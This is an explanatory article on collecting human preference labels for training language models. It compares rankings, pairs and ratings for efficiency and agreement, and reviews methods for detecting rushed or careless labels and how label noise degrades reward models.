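A complete ranking of K responses shows the developer which of any two the rater preferred, which gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. Comparing a single pair takes 4.5 minutes. Ranking four responses takes at least 8.5 minutes and yields six pairs, which would take 27 minutes if raters judged each pair separately.

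| Set size | Reading time | Pairs | Minutes per pair | Maximum information | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 minutes | 1 | 4.5 | 1 bit | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6.5 minutes | 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 bits | 0.40 |
| 4 | 8.5 minutes | 6 | 1.4 | 4.6 bits | 0.54 |
| 9 | 18.5 minutes | 36 | 0.5 | 18.5 bits | 1.00 |

Ranking four responses provides up to 4.6 times as much information as judging one pair, in less than twice the time. Judging a pair provides at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking provides at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The ranking covers six pairs, but it provides less than the 6 bits that six unrelated pairs could provide, because some of its comparisons follow from others. If the rater puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C, she has also put A ahead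 of C.

Choosing only the best of four responses is much less efficient. It gives at most 2 bits of information for the same 8.5 minutes of reading, or 0.24 bits a minute, barely more than comparing a single pair.

Reading the prompt only once saves little time in this example. Comparing one pair of responses for each of two prompts takes 9 minutes, 30 seconds more than ranking four responses to one prompt. Almost all the gain from ranking comes from comparing each response with three others instead of one. The saving is larger when the prompt is long and the responses are short. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a 1,000-word article and two 100-word summaries take 5.0 minutes to read, and two more summaries bring the total to 5.9 minutes.

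### Why the gain is smaller than it looks

These maximums assume that every order is equally likely beforehand and that the rater makes no mistakes. If 20% of labels are flipped, a pair label carries only about 0.28 bits. Mistakes also reduce the information in rankings, where one mistake can reverse several pairs.

Suppose one of four responses about the dog that ate chocolate gets the dangerous dose badly wrong and belongs in last place. A rater who misses the error might rank it first, which reverses three of the six pairs. Suppose this happens in 20% of rankings. If three raters each judged one of those pairs independently with the same error rate, each label would still be wrong 20% of the time, but all three would be wrong together less than 1% of the time.

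If errors in the six pairs from a ranking of four responses have an average correlation of ρ, the six pairs carry roughly as much information as 6 / (1 + 5ρ) independent pairs. A rater could judge 1.9 separate pairs in the 8.5 minutes it takes to read a set of four, so ranking is more efficient if ρ is below about 0.44. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for language-model responses. The formula also ignores that separate pairs can cover more prompts.

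Ranking also multiplies the effect of shortcuts. A hurried rater who sorts nine responses by length produces 36 comparisons that all favor the longer response, while the same shortcut on a single pair produces only one.

The reading times also exclude the time spent comparing responses. Even with the best possible method, sorting four responses takes up to five comparisons, and sorting nine takes up to 19. At 30 seconds per comparison, that adds up to 2.5 minutes for four responses and 9.5 minutes for nine, compared with half a minute for a pair. These estimates assume that the rater remembers every response, but nine responses of 480 words total more than 4,300 words, so she will probably have to reread some. With a 15-minute timer, she couldn't finish reading all nine even once.

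### From the best of four to rankings of nine

In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters hired through Scale AI chose the best of four responses. The tasks were continuing a passage in a given style and summarizing articles or online posts. The researchers showed four options to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more responses. That makes sense for summaries, where the source text is much longer than the responses.

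Their reward model used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. If the four responses have scores a, b, c and d, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A is chosen) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d)

If response A has a score of 2 and three other responses each have a score of 1, raters will prefer A to any one of the others 73% of the time but choose it as the best of the four only 48% of the time. Equally careful raters will therefore agree less often on the best of four than on the better of two, so raw agreement percentages aren't comparable across set sizes.

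The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on these four-way choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on whether a continuation had the right sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries. Everyone chose from four options, so the set size alone can't explain the lower agreement with the hired raters. The researchers had a clearer idea of what they wanted, and they may also have taken more care.

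Some raters took a shortcut by checking whether a summary copied sentences from the source, because copied sentences are usually accurate. The trained models learned to copy whole sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the shortcut may be partly responsible. The instructions also told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so even a careful rater might have favored copied summaries.

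For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked about 40 contractors for complete rankings. It showed them four to nine responses per prompt to speed up data collection, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Before ranking the responses, contractors scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered up to 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. A set of nine could therefore require 108 entries before the ranking. Scoring first probably helped with memory, since a contractor could sort the responses by score and then compare only those with similar scores.

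Sets of nine were practical partly because the responses seem to have been short. The example answers that contractors wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, or roughly 65 words. Nine responses of that length take about two and a half minutes to read, whereas nine of 480 words take 18 minutes. The model's responses may have been longer than the contractors' answers, but using sets of nine with today's long responses would still give raters far more work.

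When the researchers shuffled all the pairs from the rankings together, the reward model overfitted. It fitted the training labels too closely and did worse on new ones. With nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same responses repeatedly even in a single pass through the data.

Their remedy was to process all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each response once, calculates the loss for every pair, and averages them:

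loss for one prompt = average over its pairs of −log P(preferred response wins)

Here P is the Bradley–Terry probability. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons. It also reduced the computation, since the model no longer scored each of the nine responses eight times.

One misplaced response can affect several of the pairs in this average. Suppose the reward model gives four responses scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the rater ranks them in that order, the average loss is 0.21. If she puts the best response last and leaves the others in order, she reverses three of the six pairs and the average loss rises to 1.21. Training on each of those three pairs pushes down the best response's score.

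Averaging also means a prompt with 36 pairs doesn't automatically count six times as much in training as a prompt with six. The 33,207 training prompts could have produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties, but the number of prompts better indicates how much independent evidence they had.

Other projects, including MultiPref, HelpSteer3 and a 2020 OpenAI summarization project, showed raters two responses at a time. Pairs are simpler to explain and limit the effect of one careless judgement.

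In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, five experts read AI-written research reports in sets of three and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, or about 16 minutes for each of the three possible pairs. That is slightly more than the 10 to 15 minutes Lv and colleagues recommended for judging a single pair of reports. The reports and raters differed, so this doesn't mean that sets of three are slower, but ranking three reports at once didn't obviously save time per pair.

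OpenAI was again using larger sets in 2026. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, summarize what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of responses. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, each set had four responses, and contractors scored each one from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). They also had to identify at least three ways in which the responses matched or departed from the model's intended behavior.

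Showing four responses at once may suit this work because raters can take a long time to understand the request. They may have to read an entire conversation and a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. At the rate one contractor gave, more than $50 an hour, rereading all that for every pair would be expensive.

Scores also let the developer see whether all four responses are bad, which a ranking can't show. But they produce ties. If contractors chose scores at random, about 65% of sets of four would contain at least one tie, and real scores probably cluster more than random ones. A tied pair provides no preference label unless the contractor also ranks the responses.

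### One to four translations on a screen

The most direct test of set size comes from translation. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators judged Japanese translations of English news, social media posts and short videos. The 97 segments, each roughly a paragraph, came from 38 documents. Nine translations came from AI systems and one from a person, and the researchers added two duplicates to check whether raters gave the same translation the same score twice.

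Raters saw one, two, three or four translations at a time. They marked minor and major errors in each, then gave it a score from 0 to 100. Each rater worked with every set size, in random order, which removes some of the differences between people that make other comparisons hard to interpret. Raters saw all the translations of a particular document in sets of the same size.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated segment | Errors marked per segment | Disagreement between raters | Rater's disagreement with herself |
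|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points |

Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the time per segment by 31%. Raters disagreed least with each other when they saw three translations and were most consistent with themselves when they saw four. Disagreement here is the average difference between two scores for the same translation.

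The total time for each source segment, calculated by multiplying the time per segment by the number of translations, was 78 seconds for one translation, 111 for two, 161 for three and 237 for four. The second translation added 33 seconds, the third 50 and the fourth 76. If the only effect of showing translations together were that raters read the source once, each extra translation would have added about the same amount of time. Instead, the fourth added almost as much time as judging a translation on its own, as would be expected if memory load and comparison time grew with each translation.

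Part of the time saving may come from marking fewer errors. Raters marked 1.9 errors per segment when they saw one translation and 1.5 when they saw three at once. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. The lower error count is surprising because Zouhar and colleagues expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help raters find it in others. Raters may have overlooked real errors in larger sets, or they may have been too picky when they had nothing to compare a translation with. The study had no list of known errors to test these explanations against.

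### How certain the translation results are

The 99% confidence intervals for disagreement between raters extend about one point either way, so the improvement from 20.0 points with one translation to 17.0 with three is probably real. However, the interval for three translations slightly overlaps those for two and four. For raters' disagreement with themselves, the intervals for one, three and four translations all overlap. Raters were less consistent with themselves when shown two translations than one, but more consistent when shown four than three, and no simple account of memory or fatigue explains that pattern.

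The duplicates might have made raters look more consistent in the largest sets. If the software placed the 12 translations at random, a translation and its duplicate would appear on the same screen 27% of the time in sets of four, 18% in sets of three and 9% in sets of two. A rater who sees identical text twice on one screen will probably give it the same score. A fairer test would measure consistency only for duplicates shown on separate screens.

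Disagreement fell partly because the scores were closer together. The average scores of the best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart when raters saw one translation at a time and 18.7 points apart when they saw three. The differences raters were trying to measure therefore shrank by 17%, slightly more than the 15% drop in disagreement.

A better test compares the ranking of systems from a random part of the data with the ranking from all of it. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, sets of three scored 0.813 and single translations 0.802. Three was still the best of the four set sizes, but by a small margin.

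The time savings also varied by type of material. For news, the time per segment fell from 81 seconds with one translation to 43 with three. For social media posts, it was about the same with one translation (55 seconds) as with three (56), and lowest with two (39). When the researchers asked raters how many translations they could handle at once at most, two people answered two, three answered three and one answered four.

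Better instructions may matter as much as set size. In a smaller trial, different raters judged one translation at a time, using either an established method or the new study's clearer guidelines, detailed tutorial and labeled scale. The new version reduced disagreement from 15.9 points to 13.4, about as much as showing three translations at once instead of one did in the main study. Raters using it took 11% longer and marked more errors.

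Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which is reasonable for similar translation work, although the evidence for three over two is thin. Three is less clearly right for chatbot responses. Translations of the same paragraph say nearly the same thing, so the second is easier to read than the first. The source is also about as long as each translation, so reading it once for all three saves a lot of time. But two chatbot responses to a short question can be much longer than the question and give completely different advice.

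### How neighboring responses affect a score

A response can look worse next to a very good one. To measure this, Zouhar and colleagues compared the scores that the same system received alongside stronger and weaker competitors. Strong competitors lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points out of 100 on average. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the set size and how the researchers measured the competitors' strength.

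The effect is small, but some systems had very close scores. With three translations on screen, the top two systems averaged 83.2 and 82.6, and two in the middle were 0.1 points apart. Random grouping should give every system a similar mix of neighbors. But if a developer always showed a new model beside the strongest competitor, and older models beside weak ones, the new model could look slightly worse than it is.

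Rankings are less affected by this problem than separate scores are. If an excellent response lowers the scores of two weaker ones by the same amount, their order stays the same. The order could still change if the excellent response draws attention to a flaw that only one of the weaker responses has, though the rater may then have learned something useful.

Set size also changed average scores. Across the ten systems, scores averaged 72.9 when raters saw one translation at a time, 79.7 with two, and about 77 with three or four. A developer who switched from single responses to pairs halfway through a project could mistake the higher scores for an improvement in the model.

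Raters also gave closer scores to translations on the same screen. In sets of three, two translations differed by an average of 12.9 points when they shared a screen and 17.8 when they didn't. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing translations together makes raters more consistent. It could also mean that raters adjust their standards on each screen, which would make scores from different screens harder to compare. Either way, putting two models' responses on the same screen is safer when the difference between them matters.

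### Ratings, pairs and rankings

Scoring responses is a different task from choosing between them, even when the rater reads the same material. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving responses absolute scores. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful for training, so the researchers used comparisons instead.

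*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how closely the experts' rankings matched. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for pairs in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and attribute (such as composition or use of color).

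The experts made about 12 times as many pairwise judgements (45,900) as ratings (3,750), but Zhao and colleagues report that pairs still did better when the numbers were equal. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the coarse rating scale. Each expert rated 50 paintings with only five grades, so many paintings had to share a grade. The ratings were still useful, because pairs alone can't show whether the best painting in a group is excellent or merely adequate. The researchers ended up combining the two methods.

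In a smaller study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate ten image captions from 1 to 5 and make two sets of ten comparisons. People were faster on average when comparing than when rating, and agreed more. When they compared captions for different images, two people made the same choice 95% of the time (a kappa of 0.85). For ratings, the average correlation between two people was 0.65.

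Those comparisons were easy, however. In at least eight of the ten, the captions' scores in the original dataset differed by 1.9 points or more on the five-point scale. Closer pairs would probably have taken longer, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Minni and colleagues also cite a study of paintings in which comparing took 60% less time than rating. Comparing may still not save time overall, because a developer may need more comparisons than ratings to cover the same items.

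For language-model responses, the best available figures come from projects that each used one format. The table shows their agreement rates converted to kappa, which corrects for the different levels of chance agreement. The conversion for InstructGPT ignores ties and is based on the assumption that the published rates refer to pairs. Ties in the three-way rankings make the level of chance agreement uncertain.

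| Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two long reports | Hired raters with each other | 71% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Ranking three long reports | Experts with each other | 55% | 33–50% | 0.10–0.33 |
| Best of four short texts | Researchers with each other | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Best of four summaries | Researchers with hired raters | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
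| Best of four continuations, for sentiment | Researchers with hired raters | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ranking four to nine InstructGPT responses | Hired raters with each other | 73–77% | 50% | 0.45–0.55 |

Kappa was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pairs, the researchers' four-way choices and InstructGPT's rankings of up to nine responses. Larger sets don't make agreement fall sharply when the texts are short. The table doesn't show much more than that because the text lengths, instructions and raters all differed.

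Time is even harder to compare. Of the projects in the table, only those with long reports give useful times, and one of those times is a recommended pace. A proper test would randomly assign raters to see two, three or four responses to the same prompts, then measure the time per set and how often raters reversed their own preferences a few days later. It would need both short and long responses, because four 60-word responses take about a minute to read and four 500-word responses take more than eight.

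## How rushed labels are detected

Developers look for signs of rushed labels, such as very little time spent on a task or wrong answers to questions with known answers. Each check catches some kinds of carelessness and misses others. None directly measures the flip rate, the share of labels that would have been different with more time and rest, because nobody knows what the rater would have chosen under those conditions.

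### Minimum handling time

The simplest check is to reject any label that arrived too quickly for the rater to have read the text. Given the limit on reading speed described earlier, a developer could reject any comparison of two 500-word responses that took less than a minute. A rater who takes 70 seconds would pass without having read them properly. But a much higher minimum would also reject labels from raters who stopped reading early because one response was plainly wrong.

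Qarout and colleagues concluded from their search-relevance experiment that a minimum time can filter out workers who judge at random, but that completion time is otherwise a poor guide to quality. The experiment had no quality controls, so careless workers had no reason to hide their speed. A careless rater who knows about a minimum can leave the task open until enough time has passed.

### Why a quick answer is ambiguous

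A quick answer may come from a careless rater, a skilled rater or an easy pair. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell which. Seven English and psychology undergraduates each judged the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories, with one story in each pair from a reasoning model such as GPT-5 and the other from a model such as GPT-4o. For each pair, they made six choices, including which story was more engaging and which they preferred overall.

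The readers' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Everyone judged the same pairs, so easier material can't explain the difference. The stories averaged about 450 words, so to finish both in 108 seconds, the fastest reader would have had to read 500 words a minute, about twice the usual adult speed, with no time left for the six choices.

The researchers kept the labels of one fast reader, an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace throughout. Removing these labels changed the reasoning models' win rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing the labels of some slower readers did.

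The steady pace and the small change do not rule out carelessness. Someone who skims every pair also works at a steady pace. The reasoning models won 55.2% of the overall preference votes, so removing one of the seven readers would have changed that figure by less than one point even if that reader had chosen at random every time.

In one set of 20 pairs, the fastest reader preferred GPT-5's story 80% of the time. Random choices would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time, so the reader probably wasn't choosing at random. The reader may still have used a shortcut, such as picking the story with shorter sentences. Readers as a group tended to prefer those stories, and short sentences are easy to notice while skimming.

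The readers agreed with each other on only 53.8% of judgements, when chance alone would give 50%, so comparing their answers doesn't settle whether they rushed. The researchers found signs that individual readers consistently valued different qualities, but don't rule out noise or fatigue. In a survey afterward, three readers reported fatigue, and one of them said it would have changed their answers, although everyone's pace had stayed stable.

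The researchers also describe a pair on which all seven readers chose the same story, as an example of how readers agree when one story is clearly better. But if all seven had chosen at random, about one pair in 60 would still have been unanimous. The readers' comments are more convincing, since one reader quoted a line from the winning story.

### Gold items and hidden repeats

Gold items, tasks with known answers, work well for catching raters who choose at random, because such raters get half of the two-way choices wrong. They work less well when the answer is a matter of taste, and the official answer can be wrong. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot study in which crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official answers, and the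 researchers never found out why. If the researchers had used those answers as gold items, they would have rejected good workers.

Some developers add simple attention checks, such as asking for the third word on the page. McDonnell and colleagues point out that workers can easily recognize these questions and answer them correctly without doing the real task carefully.

In a hidden repeat, the developer shows a rater an item again once she is unlikely to remember it, and checks whether her answer has changed. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that many recorded preferences aren't genuine, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

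The table compares four imaginary raters. It assumes that the careful rater gets 95% of gold items right, that mistakes on the first and second viewings are independent, and that the longer response is the right answer to 80% of the gold items.

| Rater | Chance of getting at least 8 of 10 gold items right | Same answer on a hidden repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every pair carefully | 99% | 91% |
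| Guesses on 40% of pairs | 59% | 65% |
| Guesses on every pair | 5% | 50% |
| Always chooses the longer response | 68% | 100% |

Hidden repeats and gold items both catch most raters who guess every time. A rater who always chooses the longer response looks better on hidden repeats than a careful rater, because a simple rule is easy to apply consistently. To catch this rater, a developer needs gold items in which the shorter response is clearly better.

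Showing a rater 20 pairs twice also gives only a rough estimate of their consistency. A rater who guesses on 40% of pairs would give the same answer both times on at least 16 of the 20 about one time in nine.

Failing a hidden repeat doesn't prove that a rater was careless. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people have no real preference about a routine greeting. Another person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and the researchers suspect that the 47 came from careless reading.

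They judged that 25 of 44 changed scores on identical content reflected no real preference, and that only four were measurement errors like the 47. This was their interpretation of the content, since the scores alone can't show why someone changed them. The person who scored the greeting may also have been clicking carelessly. Repeats are more informative when the item gives people something definite to judge.

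### Runs of identical answers

A rater who clicks the left-hand response every time is easy to catch if the software randomizes which response goes on the left. But careful raters will sometimes choose the same side many times in a row by chance. Over 60 pairs, a careful rater has about a 5% chance of at least one run of ten. If a developer flagged every such run, 100 careful raters who each judged 60 pairs a day would trigger about five false alarms daily.

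This check misses raters who alternate between sides or click at random. It also misses those who always choose the longer response, because the longer response isn't always on the same side.

When raters assign categories, a long run of identical labels may reflect the material, as with the mostly neutral and negative tweets in the Setswana study. One of Qarout and colleagues' batches began with 27 irrelevant documents, so a worker who made no mistakes would have given the same answer 27 times in a row.

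### Asking for written reasons

Requiring raters to give a reason makes careless answers more work. In their main experiment, McDonnell and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge the relevance of 700 web pages. In one version of the task, workers only gave a rating, while in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. Both versions paid $0.05 per judgement, and five workers judged each page.

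| Measure | Rating only | Rating with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per judgement, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The improvements in the table came without anyone checking the reasons workers gave. Having to find a supporting passage may have made workers read more carefully, and it may also have put off careless workers. When the researchers kept only judgements whose supporting passages overlapped with another worker's, the combined accuracy rose further, from 92% to 96%.

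The two-second difference applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgements. Beginners took noticeably longer when they gave reasons, and they needed more tasks to reach full speed. McDonnell and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which giving reasons roughly doubled the time that two trusted raters needed.

A second person can also check a worker's reasons. In a third version of the task, reviewers saw the first worker's rating and supporting passage, then confirmed or changed the rating. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. The paper reports that the reviewer fixed 82% of the first worker's errors and introduced none, but the figures behind this claim imply 96% accuracy, so they probably describe all four reviewers combined.

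Requiring raters to quote a passage as evidence may help less with preference labels than with relevance labels. A passage can show that a page is relevant, but a passage from response A doesn't show that the rater read response B. Asking for a passage from each response would help, and software could confirm that the passages exist. A free-text reason such as "more detailed" is much harder to check, and raters who already use chatbots for their work can have a chatbot write it.

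### Response time as a signal of preference strength

Some researchers treat a quick choice as useful information. In the drift-diffusion model, people choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly, so response times can reveal differences in preference strength that are hard to see from the choices alone. Suppose raters with a boundary of 1 judge two pairs, one with a drift (strength of preference) of 2 and one with a drift of 4. They choose the better response 98% of the time in the first pair and 99.97% in the second. Telling those rates apart would take a lot of labels, but the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25 units.

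With a boundary of 1, the model gives a simple formula for the drift:

drift = average choice / average decision time

A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1. For the first pair, the average choice is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482, so the drift is 0.964 / 0.482 = 2.

Sawarni and colleagues build on this formula. They prove that, for simple reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, and that adding response times makes it grow much more slowly. Adding response times also improved the estimates in their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including for preferences between images. Response times are harder to use with long texts, because much of the recorded time goes to reading.

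Kaufmann and colleagues designed their ResponseRank method to depend less on exact response times. In their test on MultiPref, they took two comparisons at a time, both by the same rater and with texts of similar length, and assumed that the rater had a stronger preference in the faster one. They then trained the reward model to give that comparison the larger gap in scores.

If the model gives the preferred response a lead of s₁ in the faster comparison and s₂ in the slower one, the probability it assigns to this ordering is

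P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

Training maximizes this probability. The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero and pushes both preferred responses ahead of their rivals. The loss is 0.72 when s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, and 1.53 if the model swaps the two gaps.

Comparing a rater's times with each other accounts for her usual speed, but it doesn't show why she was faster on a particular pair. If she rushed because her shift was ending, her speed would be mistaken for a strong preference.

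Kaufmann and colleagues tried several ways of estimating preference strength on MultiPref. The table shows the average scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, over 30 training runs.

| Measure of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry training) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Rater's own statement (slight or clear preference) | 53.2% |
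| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Ordering by response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ordinary training. Using agreement between raters raised the score by 3.0 points. The researchers suggest that response time failed because MultiPref's recorded times included the time raters spent answering extra questions and justifying their choices. If so, asking raters for written reasons can make response times less useful, unless the software records the time of the choice separately.

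In simulations where response times did reflect preference strength, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61–83% as much data. The failure on MultiPref therefore doesn't rule out using response times from a simpler task.

The gain from using agreement required extra labels, which the scores don't account for. Each reward model trained on only one of the four labels for each pair, but the agreement measure used all four. Ordinary training might also have improved if it had used all four.

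### What filtering can remove

After running these checks, a developer must decide whether to discard the suspicious labels. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of discarding such labels from the harm ratings in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). For that dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests.

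Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A request counted as harmful if most of five randomly chosen raters scored it above 50. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them made borderline requests more likely to count as harmful.

The paper's appendix gives a smaller effect for this filter. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 verdicts (11%), while keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11 verdicts. These add up to 28 of the 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two.

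"Inconsistent" here has nothing to do with changing an answer on a hidden repeat. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance in random groups of the same size

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across random requests. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them all between 70 and 90. The first rater will probably look less consistent, but she may be separating harmless questions about privacy from dangerous ones, while the second may be reacting to the topic. Li and colleagues had an AI model write requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater could have good reason to spread her scores widely.

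The study didn't measure fatigue and had no correct harm scores, so it can't show that the less consistent raters were tired or wrong. They may have thought that fewer requests were harmful. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower scores, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably didn't remove one demographic group. It did remove many of the more lenient judgements.

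Some ratings look careless. One person gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a zero to a very similar request. It is hard to think of a view that would justify both scores. The rater may have misunderstood the technical language, rushed or clicked in the wrong place. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies remained even among people who passed attention checks, which makes inattention a less likely explanation overall.

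Filtering by agreement poses a more direct risk to minority views. Suppose that on contested pairs, 70% of raters prefer a detailed response and 30% prefer a brief one, and everyone judges carefully. A rater in the majority will agree with another randomly chosen rater about 70% of the time, and one in the minority about 30%. Someone who picks responses at random will agree about 50% of the time. A developer who removes everyone with an agreement rate below 40% will keep the random rater and remove the minority. The remaining raters will agree with each other much more, but their labels will no longer represent the people who prefer brief responses.

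Including obvious pairs reduces this risk. If careful raters all agree on 80% of the pairs and split as before on the rest, the agreement rates become 94% for the majority, 86% for the minority and 50% for the coin-tosser. A cutoff of 60% removes only the coin-tosser, though a cutoff of 90% would still remove the minority too. Judging raters only on obvious pairs would protect minority views even better, but someone who skims can usually get those pairs right.

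Filtering can also backfire in training, as it did in a summarization project covered later. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model. They suggest the milder option of giving doubtful labels less weight, and they recommend reviewing flagged raters individually before excluding them. Written reasons would help with that review, because a rater who can point to the passage behind an unpopular choice gives the developer grounds to keep the label.

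## What rushed labels do to the trained model

Checks and filters miss some rushed labels, which go into training with the rest. If their errors are random, the developer mostly needs more labels, but if they are biased in one direction, the model learns that bias and training can exaggerate it.

### The cost of random flips

Suppose a share p of careful labels would favor response A over response B, and each label comes out reversed with probability ε, whatever the pair. A recorded label favors A either because a careful label for A survived or because a careful label for B flipped:

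observed share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If a fraction p of careful labels would favor response A, and rushing flips each label with probability ε, A's lead over an even split shrinks from p − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). For example, if 60% of careful labels would favor A and the flip rate is 10%, 58% of the recorded labels favor A, so the lead falls from 10 points to 8.

Detecting a smaller lead takes more labels. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, the standard error of a share measured from n labels is about 0.5/√n. Halving the lead therefore quadruples the labels needed, and a flip rate of ε multiplies them by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table shows how many labels it takes for A's lead to reach two standard errors. The first column uses the effort model of Liu and colleagues, in which careless labels are random, so half of them are correct.

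| Labels made by coin toss | Flip rate | Share of labels favoring A | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 100 |
| 20% | 10% | 58% | 156 |
| 40% | 20% | 56% | 278 |
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 625 |
| 80% | 40% | 52% | 2,500 |

If raters choose at random for one label in five, the developer needs about 56% more labels to compensate, and if they do so for two in five, about 2.8 times as many.

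Published noise rates for real datasets are high. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites earlier work in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences were noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from Anthropic. These rates include honest disagreement, so they aren't flip rates in the sense used here. If the full 39% were random flips, each label would carry about a twentieth of the information in a careful one.

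Random flips don't change which response should get the higher score, as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. With a flip rate of 10%, a reward model that fits the labels turns true gaps of 1 and 5 into gaps of about 0.8 and 2.1. No gap can exceed about 2.2, because one label in ten goes to B even if every careful rater prefers A. A dangerous error that should look five times as bad as a minor one then looks less than three times as bad. Lowering the boundary in the drift-diffusion model instead shrinks every gap by the same factor.

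### Experiments that add noise on purpose

Researchers measure how labeling errors affect a trained model by corrupting some of a set of labels they treat as correct. Gao and colleagues trained a large model on human preferences and used its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. The large model labeled the pairs, and the researchers added noise to the labels at rates from 5% to 50%.

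They trained the smaller model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. They then measured the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response beat the untrained model's, again as judged by the large model. They did this for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful conversation.

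Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels were random.

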